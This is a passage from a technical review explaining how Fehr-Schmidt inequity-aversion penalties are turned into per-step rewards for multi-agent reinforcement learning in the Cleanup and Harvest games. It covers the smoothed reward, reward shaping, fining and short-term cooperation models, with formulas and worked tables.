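Learning was also fragile. Utility rises as an agent demands more, then drops abruptly to zero when the deal fails. With the original learning rule, an agent near this edge could shift its mean demand by as much as a million, and an agent that had asked for too much could get stuck at zero utility. De Jong and colleagues limited the size of each step and made agents lower their demands when both trials paid nothing. In the two-agent Nash game, agents always kept up an acceptable division through all 10,000 rounds with these changes and never did without them. In groups of 100 with rejection, the modified rule still succeeded in only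 81% of ultimatum runs and 45% of Nash runs, until de Jong and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth.

Each round of these experiments was a complete game with a single set of pay-offs at the end, so the agents never had to decide when to compare their earnings or over how long a period.

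## Turning the utility function into a reward for games played over time

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples one at a time over 1,000 steps, and two agents rarely collect one in the same step. The Fehr-Schmidt formula takes a single payoff for each player, so a designer who uses it as a reward has to decide which earnings to compare, and when.

### Comparing single steps or whole episodes

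The simplest option is to apply the formula to the rewards of each step, but a single reward, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, gives little indication of who is ahead. Suppose agents A and B each eat an apple every 10 steps, with B always 5 steps after A. They earn equal amounts, but A loses β each time it eats, because it is 1 ahead for that step, and α each time B eats, because it is 1 behind. If B never eats, A still loses β per apple. The penalty for being ahead has become a fixed deduction for eating, and it applies even to an agent that has earned nothing for 500 steps before reaching an apple.

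The designer could instead compare totals at the end of the episode. This measures the inequality correctly, but the penalty comes long after the actions that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at step 200 gives a penalty at step 1,000 only 0.0003 of its full weight. This is the same kind of delay that already makes restraint hard to learn.

### The smoothed reward

Hughes and colleagues chose something in between. They keep a running sum of each agent's extrinsic rewards in which older rewards count less:

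$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a number the designer chooses. Each step multiplies the old sum by γλ and adds the new reward. The sum would be the latest reward if γλ were 0, and the agent's total since the start of the episode if it were 1. With an illustrative γλ of 0.96, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.66 ten steps later, 0.5 after 17 steps and 0.13 after 50.

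Hughes and colleagues compare this sum to an eligibility trace, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The trace is a fading record of an agent's recent situations, which lets the algorithm credit a reward to several of them at once. The smoothed reward is instead a fading record of rewards. In the paper's reviews, published by NIPS (2018), one reviewer singled out this construction as a way to experiment with many other utility functions that go beyond an agent's own reward.

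With smoothing, A's penalty for being ahead of B is much smaller when they take turns than when only A eats, although A is still penalized for taking turns. Once they have been alternating for a while, A's smoothed reward is 2.98 just after it eats and B's is 2.43. Five steps later B eats and the two numbers swap. With β = 0.05, A's total penalty for being ahead is about 0.13 per apple it eats. If B never eats, the penalty is 1.25 per apple. Comparing rewards at single steps gave a penalty of 0.05 per apple in both cases.

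An agent that eats every 10 steps has a smoothed reward of about 2.5 on average, whether it has done so for 200 steps or 900. The smoothed reward measures how fast an agent has been earning recently and gives little information about its total. If one agent eats 100 apples in the first 200 steps and then stops, its lead over an agent that never ate has almost vanished 150 steps later. The equality index would still include the full difference because it uses returns for the whole episode.

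Hughes and colleagues do not report their λ, so it is unclear how far back their agents' comparisons reached. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used the same two games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, with a single factor of 0.975 in place of γλ, so an apple loses half its weight in the comparison after 27 steps. They argue that a social preference should not depend much on the exact timing of different players' rewards. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) used λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 in *Fairness over Equality*. The product is 0.891, so an apple loses half its weight after 6 steps.

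### The reward at each step

The smoothed rewards take the place of the final pay-offs in the two penalties. Let $d_i^t$ be the average amount by which the others are ahead of agent $i$, and $l_i^t$ the average amount by which agent $i$ is ahead of them, with zero for anyone who is not ahead:

$$d_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{0,\ e_j^t - e_i^t\}, \qquad l_i^t = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{0,\ e_i^t - e_j^t\}.$$

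In the version that Demir and colleagues give, agent $i$ then learns from

$$\hat r_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\, d_i^t - \beta\, l_i^t.$$

The first term is still the ordinary reward of the current step. Only the social term uses the smoothed rewards. Training then goes as follows:

1. Each agent observes its 15×15 window and the current smoothed rewards of all the agents.
2. Each agent's policy picks an action, and the environment gives every agent its extrinsic reward.
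3. The program updates all the smoothed rewards.
4. For each agent, the program works out the two penalties and subtracts them from the extrinsic reward. Hughes and colleagues call the result the subjective reward.
5. After a number of steps, the learning algorithm computes advantages from the subjective rewards and updates the policy and the critic.
6. When a new episode starts, all the smoothed rewards go back to zero.

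The learning algorithm does not have to change. The critic learns to predict future subjective reward, including future penalties. If it predicts the same penalty whatever the agent does, that penalty cancels out of the advantage, so only the part of the penalty that depends on the agent's action affects the policy.

Two situations can look identical in an agent's window but lead to different penalties because the agents earned different amounts beforehand. Showing agents the smoothed rewards lets the critic account for this difference. But it also means that agents need information about each other's earnings whenever they act, even after training has ended.

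Wang and colleagues used a different design, in which agents had a memory and received their own latest extrinsic reward, social term and action as inputs. The critic had two parts, one to predict extrinsic reward and one to predict the social term.

### Five steps of play

In this example, five agents have α = 5, β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.96. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these values of α and β. Agent A eats at steps 1 and 4, agent B eats at step 3, and the other three eat nothing.

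| Step | Who eats | Smoothed reward of A | Smoothed reward of B | Subjective reward of A | Subjective reward of B | Subjective reward of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | nobody | 0.96 | 0 | −0.05 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 3 | B | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.96 | −2.40 |
| 4 | A | 1.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | −1.19 | −3.56 |
| 5 | nobody | 1.81 | 0.92 | −0.08 | −1.14 | −3.41 |

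At step 1, A is ahead of each of the four others by 1 and loses 0.05 in reward. Each of the others is behind one agent by 1 and loses 5/4 = 1.25. At step 3, A and B have eaten one apple each, but B counts as slightly ahead because it ate its apple more recently. A therefore loses 0.10 for being behind B and 0.03 for being ahead of the other three.

Over the five steps, A collects 2 apples and receives a total subjective reward of 1.61. B collects 1 apple and ends with −3.82. Each of the others ends with −11.82, although the group has collected only 3 apples.

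### How penalties add up

The penalties depend on the size of the gap at every step, so an agent pays for the same lead again and again. Suppose all the agents are level, one of them eats an apple, and then nobody eats for a long time. The eater's lead is 1, then 0.96, then 0.92, and so on. With β = 0.05, its penalties come to

$$\beta\left(1 + \gamma\lambda + (\gamma\lambda)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda} = \frac{0.05}{0.04} = 1.25.$$

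The apple was worth 1, so by this count the agent would have done better to leave it. Discounting reduces the total penalty slightly, since later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty falls to 1.01, and the agent roughly breaks even.

The result depends heavily on the decay factor. For β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, one apple's lead over everyone costs:

| γλ | Steps until an apple counts half | Total cost | Total cost, discounted |
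|---|---|---|---|
| 0.891 (as in Demir and colleagues) | 6 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.96 (illustrative) | 17 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.975 (as in Wang and colleagues) | 27 | 2.00 | 1.44 |

Depending on the decay factor λ, the same β can make an apple somewhat less attractive or not worth eating at all. A weight from one paper therefore means little in another without its λ, so Hughes and colleagues' paper leaves a real gap by not reporting λ.

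Dividing a per-step weight by 1 − γλ gives its rough equivalent in the original formula. With γλ = 0.96, an α of 5 corresponds to 125 and a β of 0.05 corresponds to 1.25. An agent can therefore exceed Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1 for β with a weight that looks small.

These totals assume that the gap closes only through fading. If others eat soon afterwards, the eater's total penalty is much smaller, as it was for A when B took turns with it. If the eater starts out behind, the apple is worth more than 1. For example, if the four others are each 1 ahead of an agent with α = 5, eating one apple brings the agent level and avoids 125 in later penalties.

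Large weights also magnify the remaining timing problem. In the two-agent example, A and B take turns perfectly, but with α = 5, A incurs penalties totaling about 12.7 between each of B's apples and its own next one. Much of this total is outside A's control.

Fines are extrinsic rewards, so they enter the smoothed rewards too. A hit with the fining beam takes 50 from the target's smoothed reward, and with γλ = 0.96 the effect takes about 96 steps to shrink to the size of one apple. During that time the target is probably far behind everyone else. If all agents had equal smoothed rewards before the hit, each bystander with β = 0.05 receives an inequity penalty of 0.63 in the step of the hit and about 16 in total, while a target with α = 5 receives a penalty of 250 in that step alone, on top of the fine.

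### Why the term changes the game

Designers often add rewards simply to help an agent learn faster, without wanting to change what it should do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this safely. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. In the discounted sum, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state (provided the potential is zero when the episode ends). Every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, and so does each player's best reply to the others in a game with several agents. The Nash equilibria don't change either.

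Unlike potential-based shaping, inequity aversion can change which behaviour is optimal. If the potential is −0.05 times an agent's lead over everyone else, an agent that eats an apple is penalised about 0.05 and then receives small rewards as its lead fades, for a discounted total of exactly zero. An inequity-averse agent is penalised 0.05, then 0.048, then 0.046, with no later rewards to offset these penalties. In the bottom row of the table above, the penalties make it better to leave an apple that would otherwise be worth eating.

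Mohamed and colleagues point out that a social preference is meant to change which policies are optimal. This change is necessary in a social dilemma, because learning the original game faster would only bring agents to mutual defection sooner.

Hughes and colleagues say the penalties also help agents learn, in addition to changing their incentives. They call inequity aversion an "early warning system" because the penalty arrives around the time of the defection, long before the damage to the apple supply appears. Timing does seem to matter, since delaying the penalty for being ahead removed its benefit in Cleanup.

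Changing the game does not guarantee better equilibria for the group, and agents that leave too many apples uneaten lower the collective return. One NIPS reviewer listed the lack of theoretical results as a weakness. The paper's supplement contains an argument from simplified Schelling diagrams, but it leaves out the smoothed rewards. Another reviewer asked what the method was for. A designer who controls all the agents could optimize their joint reward, and one who controls only some of them might not want agents that are so easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues concede that agents averse to being ahead are quite exploitable.

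### Dictate, Give and Take apples

Before using the per-step reward in a complicated game, Hughes and colleagues checked whether it produces the behaviour the original formula predicts. They used three small games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish player gives nothing, but most people in laboratory experiments give between 10% and 50%.

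In each game, two agents collect apples in separate rooms. One of them has a button, which is the only way to affect the other. The episode ends when all the apples are gone.

| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | all in the left room | left agent | moves all the apples it has not yet eaten to the right room |
| Give apples | twice as many in the left room | left agent | adds apples to the right room at no cost to the left agent |
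| Take apples | twice as many in the left room | right agent | removes all the uneaten apples from the left room |

The button never gives its user any apples, so a selfish agent has no reason to press it, and plain A3C agents behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in Give apples and Dictate apples, even though pressing it in Dictate apples could only reduce their own food. Agents averse to being behind pressed it in Take apples, destroying the richer agent's apples for no material gain.

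The left agent in Dictate apples can control how much it shares by choosing when to press. If it presses after eating half the apples, the two agents end up equal. In the original formula, a dictator shares only if β is above 0.5. Because penalties add up over time, a per-step β of roughly 0.02 could have the same effect when γλ = 0.96.

The results show that both penalties still change learning agents' behaviour in the expected directions when they use smoothed rewards. The results are weaker evidence about human behaviour, because the match is qualitative and an inequity-averse agent had little else to learn with a single button that directly changes the inequality. The games also leave out what makes Cleanup and Harvest difficult, because the button works immediately and no third agent can undo its effect.

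### The limits of looking backwards

The smoothed reward contains only what agents have already earned, so in Cleanup it can be misleading about who is well off. Suppose one agent has just spent 50 steps cleaning the river while another ate apples. The cleaner has a smoothed reward of zero and looks poor compared with the other agent, even if the two are about to swap roles and the cleaner is about to walk into a field full of new apples.

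Suppose three agents are eating and two are cleaning. An eater level with the other eaters is ahead of two of the four other agents, so with β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.96, each extra apple adds at least 0.63 to its later penalties if the cleaners continue to earn nothing. With β = 0.1, it adds at least 1.25. The eater could narrow the gap by cleaning, which helps everyone but only after a delay. It could also stop eating, which starts to narrow the gap immediately but produces nothing.

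Mohamed and colleagues saw this second outcome. When they gave PPO agents a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating, so the penalty had to be tuned to a weak one. They attribute this to the comparison between eaters and cleaners, though they did not test that explanation in isolation. Adding an estimate of each agent's future rewards to their own version of the method helped when agents could see the whole map.

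The short memory causes a related problem. If two agents swap between cleaning and eating every 200 steps, they share the work and the apples equally over a long enough period. But at almost every moment one agent's smoothed reward is far above the other's, so both penalties apply. The reward term therefore favours agents that share in the short run over agents that take long turns, even if their final returns are the same.

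Another difficulty is that the penalties ignore whether an agent got ahead by luck. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents respond to outcomes and make no predictions, a known weakness in games with a lot of randomness.

An obvious remedy is to compare agents' expected future rewards. Wang and colleagues tried this by replacing each smoothed reward with the critic's estimate of that agent's future extrinsic reward. In their experiments, a small neural network tuned by simulated evolution turned these estimates into the social term, so this was not a direct test of the Fehr-Schmidt penalties. The forward-looking version generally earned less than the backward-looking one and was less stable. In Harvest, it also led to more fining and less equality. Wang and colleagues suggest this is probably because the critics must learn good estimates before the comparison becomes useful, whereas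 the smoothed reward needs only rewards the environment has already given.

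## How a penalty for being ahead affects cooperation

An agent that dislikes being ahead has a reason to hold back or help even when nobody punishes it. Hughes and colleagues call this the direct mechanism, because the penalty reduces what a defector gains from defecting. In the indirect mechanism, agents that dislike being behind punish defectors with the fining beam. When Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately, the penalty for being ahead helped a great deal in Cleanup but only slightly in Harvest.

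### Why cleaning shrinks the gap

Suppose γλ = 0.96, as before, and one agent in Cleanup has a smoothed reward of 5 after collecting apples, while the other four have 0. With β = 0.05, the agent immediately loses 0.25 and keeps losing some reward at every step until the gap closes.

- It can keep eating. Each further apple is worth 1 but adds 1.25 to its later penalties if the others continue to earn nothing.
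- It can stand still. Its lead fades by 4% a step, and the penalties come to 6.25 in total.
- It can clean the river. Its lead fades just as fast, and the new apples let the others catch up. If each of them eats one apple after 20 steps and another 5 steps later, the gap is gone and the penalties come to about 3.8.

A selfish agent gains nothing from apples that others eat. The inequity-averse agent reduces its penalty by about 2.5 if it cleans instead of standing still, even if it never eats any of the new apples. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard the penalty as an unambiguous signal in Cleanup. They argue that agents will quickly learn by trial and error to clean the river, since cleaning reduces the penalty fastest.

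However, this argument holds only if the new apples reach the agents that are behind. If two agents are already at the river and a third joins them, most of the extra apples go to the two still in the field, which were level with the third agent. The third agent's lead over the other cleaners shrinks faster only if they get a chance to leave the river and eat. The mechanism probably works best early in training, when agents still move between the river and the field and have no fixed roles.

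### Five inequity-averse agents in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues compared groups of five agents that all had the penalty for being ahead with groups of five plain A3C agents. They tracked collective return, the amount of waste cleaned and equality during training. In the inequity-averse groups, two agents learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group earned a large collective return. The agents didn't need the fining beam to achieve this, so the group lost little or nothing to fines.

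Hughes and colleagues present these results as learning curves, but *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which proposes a different social term for the same two games, lists final collective rewards in Cleanup of 275 for the inequity-averse agents and 89 for its own plain A3C agents. It does not specify which penalty produced the higher figure, but it was presumably the penalty for being ahead, since only that one helped in Cleanup. The two numbers come from separate experiments with separately tuned agents, so the threefold difference gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

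It is slightly odd that a preference against inequality results in two steady cleaners. If the cleaners ate nothing, the equality index could be no higher than 0.6. An agent that spends its time at the river is also seldom ahead of anyone, so the penalty hardly affects it, and why it stays there still needs explaining.

Ordinary self-interest may explain some of the cleaning. When hardly anyone else is cleaning, an agent that stops will soon run out of food, so some cleaning can increase its own reward. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that greed, rather than fear, drives defection in their version of the game. But plain A3C agents have the same interest in clean water and still fail to cooperate, so the penalty must also help agents learn to clean.

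Hughes and colleagues explain why the penalty might sustain cooperation without making free-riding unprofitable. An agent has to learn to free-ride by exploration, and will do it badly at first. An agent that already cooperates won't switch if the extra reward from free-riding is smaller than what it loses while learning. So a penalty can keep it cooperating by reducing that extra reward, even without eliminating it.

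### The smaller gain in Harvest

In Harvest, five agents with the penalty for being ahead did slightly better than plain A3C agents on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what cooperation requires in each. Cooperating in Cleanup means taking an action that reduces the penalty, while in Harvest it means refraining from eating, and the penalty is a noisy guide to when to refrain. An agent's lead depends on exactly where the apples are, which changes quickly, so it may pull ahead just because it is next to a full patch.

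The penalty is also the same for harmless and harmful eating, because an agent gains the same lead by eating one apple from a dense patch as by eating the last apple of a sparse one. If all five agents strip the orchard at the same speed, none of them is ahead for long and the penalty is small, even though this leads to the worst outcome for the group.

A Harvest group can also look restrained by accident. Occasionally one agent never learns to collect apples, so the other four have less competition and the collective return goes up. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* excludes such runs and notes that Hughes and colleagues did the same. This precaution is particularly important for a penalty on being ahead, which can teach an agent to stop collecting apples altogether. The exclusion makes the small gain in Harvest more credible, but it also removes any runs in which the penalty itself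 caused an agent to stop collecting.

One NIPS reviewer doubted that the experiments showed a benefit beyond selected games in selected settings. This doubt is partly justified for the penalty for being ahead, because the benefit is large in only one of the two games.

### What happens when the penalty comes late

Hughes and colleagues tested their claim that inequity aversion helps with temporal credit assignment by delaying the penalties until some time after the inequality arose. The delay should do limited damage if the penalties work only by lowering the total reward from defection, but it should make them ineffective if they work by giving agents a prompt signal of which behaviour was harmful.

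They ran the test once in each game, using the penalty that was more effective there:

| Game | Delayed penalty | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | for being ahead | collective return | the benefit disappeared |
| Harvest | for being behind | apples eaten | effective policing did not arise |

In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead no longer improved the group's return when it was delayed. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind encourages agents to fine those who overharvest, but agents learned to do this only when the penalty coincided with the overharvesting. If the penalty arrives long afterwards, the agent may by then be facing a different agent or none at all.

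The learning algorithm explains this result. If a penalty arrives within the $k$ steps whose rewards are used to compute the advantage, it directly lowers the advantage of the eating that caused it. A later penalty does so only if the critic has already learned to predict it, which is harder because the smoothed rewards that agents can see no longer match the penalty they are about to receive.

A late penalty can also discourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent eats for 50 steps and then cleans for 50, and every penalty arrives 50 steps late. The agent receives the penalties for eating while it is cleaning. Unless the critic predicts them, the update makes cleaning less likely.

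The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but discounting also makes a delayed penalty weaker unless the designer enlarges it to compensate. Some of the lost benefit could therefore come from the weaker incentive.

Inequity-averse agents respond to a warning that happens to come early, so the result doesn't mean that they become better at foreseeing the state of the river or the orchard. Hughes and colleagues say that the penalty for being ahead bypasses the need for long-term credit assignment, and they compare its effect to operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from rewards and punishments that closely follow its actions. Where inequality is a poor sign of future damage, as it often is in Harvest, the penalty is of little use even if it comes promptly.

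### How large the penalty has to be

The appendix of Hughes and colleagues' paper contains a simple model of the short term, before the damage from defection has appeared. Each defector earns $d$ and each cooperator earns $c$, with $d > c$. If $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate, a defector is ahead of $x$ players by $d-c$. With the penalty for being ahead, a defector's pay-off becomes

$$d - \beta\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}.$$

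(The appendix swaps the two Greek letters and calls this weight α.) A cooperator is ahead of nobody and still gets $c$. Cooperation pays more if the penalty exceeds the $d-c$ that a defector gains, which happens when

$$\frac{\beta x}{N} > 1.$$

The size of the temptation cancels out of the condition. A defector can be ahead of at most $N - 1$ of the $N$ players, so the condition requires β to be greater than 1, which exceeds the limit Fehr and Schmidt set for people.

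In the Prisoner's Dilemma with pay-offs 5, 3, 1 and 0, by contrast, a β of 0.4 was enough for a player to cooperate with a cooperator. There, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 but opens a gap of 5, because it also takes 3 away from the other player. In the short-term model, defecting doesn't hurt anyone yet, so a player who cooperates gives up $d-c$ and narrows its lead by only that amount. Fehr and Schmidt's limit rules out this kind of waste.

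The comparison suggests another reason why the penalty works better in Cleanup. In Harvest, an agent that leaves an apple on the tree forgoes it, and the other agents may not benefit for some time. Cleaning can provide others with more apples fairly soon. Suppose an agent forgoes one apple to clean, and this provides half an apple to each of the four others, all of whom are behind. The agent's lead over each of them then shrinks by 1.5 apples, so cleaning is worthwhile for any β above 0.67. The short-term model leaves out this benefit to others, so it probably overstates the β that Cleanup requires.

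The published formulas may explain why a weight of 0.05 has such an effect when the short-term model requires more than 1. Agents incur the penalty for the same lead at every step until it fades, so a weight per step acts like a much larger weight in that model. With the decay factor of 0.975 that Wang and colleagues used in the same games, the weight is effectively 40 times as large, so a β of 0.05 acts like a β of 2.

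For a group of five, the thresholds would be:

| Cooperators whom the defector is ahead of | β needed in the short-term model | Equivalent weight per step with γλ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.031 |

By this estimate, a weight of 0.05 makes cooperation the better short-term choice if at least three others cooperate. If the agent also discounts later penalties at 0.99 per step, the effective β drops from 2 to about 1.4, and all four others have to cooperate. With the faster decay used by Demir and colleagues, where γλ is 0.891, the effective β is below 0.5 and cooperation is never the better short-term choice. Repeated penalties can therefore raise the effective β enough to favor cooperation, but whether they did so in 2018 depends on a number the paper does not give.

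The model also fails to predict what happened in Cleanup. With an effective β of 2 and only two agents cleaning, a defector still earns more than a cooperator in the short term, so both cleaners should stop, but in the experiment they continued. The model treats $c$ and $d$ as given, whereas in Cleanup nobody can eat for long unless somebody cleans. One NIPS reviewer also questioned treating pay-offs as a linear function of the number of cooperators. The objection is fair for Cleanup, where apple growth stops entirely once the river is dirty enough.

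### Exploitable agents

In the short-term model, the penalty grows with the number of cooperators, so it is weakest when cooperation is rare. For example, an agent that defects is ahead of four players if those four cooperate, but hardly anyone if the others defect too. Hughes and colleagues found that the direct mechanism works only if a large proportion of the group has the penalty. They compare this with a 2015 study of seven societies by Blake and colleagues, in which people's aversion to being ahead varied by culture.

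The thresholds above suggest what proportion of agents might have to dislike being ahead. If the effective β is 2, an agent prefers to cooperate only when at least three others do. Since a purely selfish agent never cooperates in the short term, at least four of the five agents must dislike being ahead. With an effective β of 1.4, all five must. These numbers are only as reliable as the model, but they show why one or two fair-minded agents achieve so little through this penalty.

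A selfish agent can do very well in a group whose other members dislike only being ahead. Suppose it earns 100 while the four others earn 10 each. The others are not penalized for its lead, because the penalty applies only when they are ahead of another agent. They therefore have no reason to stop supplying it with apples or to fine it. A fine could even leave the free-rider behind the agent that imposed it, which would increase that agent's penalty.

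Fehr and Schmidt's condition β ≤ α excludes people who dislike being ahead but don't mind being behind. Anyone who meets it and dislikes being ahead therefore also has some reason to resist a free-rider. Testing the penalty for being ahead on its own shows its effect clearly, but it leaves out the dislike of being behind, which would protect the agent from free-riders.

Hughes and colleagues concede this weakness. The NIPS reviewer who raised it also pointed out that a study of how such preferences evolve would need to know how much reward each type of agent earns in mixed groups, since evolution favours the type that earns more. In a mixed group in Cleanup, the selfish agents would probably earn more. Wang and colleagues likewise start from evolutionary theory, which predicts that altruism won't evolve if agents meet at random and each agent's social term evolves according to that agent's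 own success. To address this, they tried matching cooperative agents with each other, and separately tried giving all the agents in a game the same social term and selecting it by the return of the whole group.

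## How a penalty for being behind affects cooperation

An agent penalized for being behind has a reason to resist a free-rider, unlike one penalized only for being ahead, because its subjective reward rises when the free-rider's earnings fall. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found that one agent with this penalty in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, although fines used up much of the gain. The penalty did not help in Cleanup.

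### What a fine is worth to the agent that fires

Take an agent with α = 5 and β = 0 in a group of five. One rival has a smoothed reward ten apples higher than the agent's, and the three bystanders are level with the agent. Leaving aside the slight fading within a single step, a successful hit changes the smoothed rewards like this:

| | Agent | Rival | Each bystander | Agent's penalty per step |
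|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hit | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 |
| After the hit | −1 | −40 | 0 | 3.75 |

Before the hit, the agent incurs a penalty of 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 at every step. The hit puts the rival far behind, which removes this penalty. But the fee of 1 for firing leaves the agent 1 behind each of the three bystanders, which adds a penalty of 5 × 3/4 = 3.75. The agent therefore loses 4.75 in the step of the hit instead of 12.5, an immediate gain of 7.75 from firing.

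The benefit of a hit lasts as long as the gap would have lasted. If γλ = 0.96 and nobody eats, the penalties for a ten-apple gap total 312.5, while the fee and the remaining penalties after a hit total about 95. The agent could also narrow the gap by eating, but an apple would be worth about 32 to it, counting the penalties it avoids, so a hit is worth nearly seven apples.

Because the fee drops the agent slightly behind everyone who was level with it, hitting the rival in this example raises the agent's total reward only if the rival leads by more than about three apples. Adding the β of 0.05 that Hughes and colleagues combined with α = 5 makes little difference. The agent ends up 39 ahead of the rival, which lowers its total reward by about 0.5 per step.

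### What the target learns

The rival gains 1 from an apple and loses 50 when it is hit. If taking an apple raises its chance of being hit by more than 2 percentage points, the rival does better to leave the apple on the tree. It can learn this without a social term because that loss is part of the extrinsic reward. One enforcer can therefore teach restraint to four plain A3C agents, whereas the penalty for being ahead changes only the incentives of the agents that have it.

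The fine also comes early, because an enforcer falls behind while its rival is still eating. If the enforcer fires then, the fine lowers the advantage of the actions the rival has just taken. Hughes and colleagues describe this as a shaping reward that discourages overconsumption at the right time and place. Consistent with this, policing failed in their delayed-penalty test.

### One enforcer in the orchard

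In the Harvest experiments, the penalty for being behind improved results over plain A3C much more than the penalty for being ahead did, and it worked even when only one of the five agents had it. Collective return, apples eaten and sustainability all rose.

Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation "grossly inefficient" because the group loses huge amounts to fines, which are counted in the collective return but not in the number of apples eaten. Each hit lowers the collective return by 51, so ten hits in an episode would cancel the gain from eating 500 more apples.

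In principle, once agents have learned to hold back to avoid being fined, the enforcer should rarely need to fine them. But a gap of three or four apples can also arise by luck, so restraint by the other agents may not be enough to stop the fining. The fine is also larger than it needs to be, which wastes more reward. In the example, a fine of 11 would have been enough to remove a ten-apple lead, but the beam always takes 50.

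More enforcers can make matters worse. Suppose all five agents have α = 5 and are level when A hits B. B is now about 50 behind everyone and incurs a penalty of almost 249 in that step. Firing at C, who has done nothing, would leave B about 57 better off, even after the fee for firing. B would gain again by firing at D, E and A. After all five hits, the agents would be roughly level again, and the group would have lost 255. A plain agent in B's place would gain nothing by firing. Mohamed and colleagues later saw groups of inequity-averse agents almost stop harvesting or fire at one another.

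### Why fining does not get the river cleaned

In Harvest, the simplest way to avoid a fine for eating is to eat less, which is also what the group needs. In Cleanup, an agent that gets hit in the apple field can stop eating, move to another part of the field or keep away from the enforcer, and none of these removes any waste. Hughes and colleagues note that punishment may help agents explore new policies but does not directly make cleaning more attractive. Agents do have a weak incentive to clean, because an agent at the river earns nothing and is seldom ahead, so others seldom have a reason to fine it. But an agent would have to try cleaning for some time to discover this, and standing idle would protect it just as well.

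The penalty also discourages agents from cleaning. Suppose three agents each eat an apple every ten steps while two clean. With γλ = 0.96, the eaters' smoothed rewards average about 2.5, so a cleaner with α = 5 loses about 9.4 per step. Leaving the river to eat one apple narrows its gap with all three eaters, which makes the apple worth about 95 to it, compared with 1 to a selfish cleaner. Leaving to punish the eaters instead would also interrupt its cleaning.

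In the supplement to their 2018 paper, Hughes and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the order in which agents learn. They argue that policing can emerge in Harvest, where agents learn to defect first, but not in Cleanup, where they learn to cooperate first. Nobody can eat in Cleanup until somebody has cleaned, so early in training there may be few large gaps in reward for an enforcer to react to. This explains why policing might start late, but it explains less well why policing does not appear afterwards, once some agents are eating and others are not.

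### The short-term model with policing

The supplement extends its short-term model to this penalty. As before, a defector earns $d$, a cooperator earns $c$, and $x$ of the $N$ players cooperate. The average pay-off exceeds a cooperator's by $(d-c)(1-x/N)$, and Hughes and colleagues assume that policing grows with this shortfall. The pay-offs become

$$\tilde C = c - \beta_C\,(d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right), \qquad \tilde D = d - \beta_D\,(d-c)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right).$$

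Here $\beta_C$ and $\beta_D$ measure how strongly the penalty and the policing together lower the pay-offs of cooperators and defectors. They have nothing to do with the β for being ahead. Subtracting one line from the other shows that cooperation pays more when

$$(\beta_D - \beta_C)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right) > 1.$$

The left-hand side shrinks as more players cooperate, so there is a share of cooperators beyond which another player would rather defect:

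| $\beta_D-\beta_C$ | Share of cooperators at which cooperation stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | cooperation never pays |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |

The paper requires only that $\beta_D > \beta_C > 0$ and then describes an equilibrium with some cooperators, but that equilibrium exists only if $\beta_D - \beta_C > 1$. With $\beta_D = 0.8$ and $\beta_C = 0.3$, for instance, defecting gives an agent a higher reward however many others cooperate.

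A fine of 50 makes that easy to achieve for an agent without a social term. If a defector gains 10 more apples than a cooperator over some stretch of play and hardly anyone else cooperates, one hit per stretch corresponds to a $\beta_D$ of 5. Cooperating lowers the reward more for an agent that is itself averse to being behind, because its penalty for being behind counts towards $\beta_C$. An α of 5 in the original formula adds about 5 to $\beta_C$, so $\beta_D$ would have to exceed 6. Under this model, a single enforcer among four plain agents may therefore induce cooperation more easily than five enforcers would, since the four have no penalty for being behind.

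Policing is most effective when cooperators are rare, while the penalty for being ahead is most effective when they are common. In the earlier model, cooperation paid only if βx/N > 1. If the two mechanisms simply add up, the condition becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{x}{N} + (\beta_D-\beta_C)\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right) > 1,$$

which holds at every level of cooperation if β and $\beta_D-\beta_C$ are both above 1. Policing could get cooperation started and aversion to being ahead could then complete it. That is only arithmetic on a simplified model, and a real enforcer with a large β would be reluctant to take 50 from anyone.

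### Whether the fines fall on defectors

All of this depends on enforcers hitting defectors more than cooperators. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. One is that the behaviour that avoids an enforcer may itself be cooperative, as in Harvest. This is plausible for an agent that eats less when the enforcer is near, but an agent can also avoid the enforcer by stripping a patch on the far side of the orchard.

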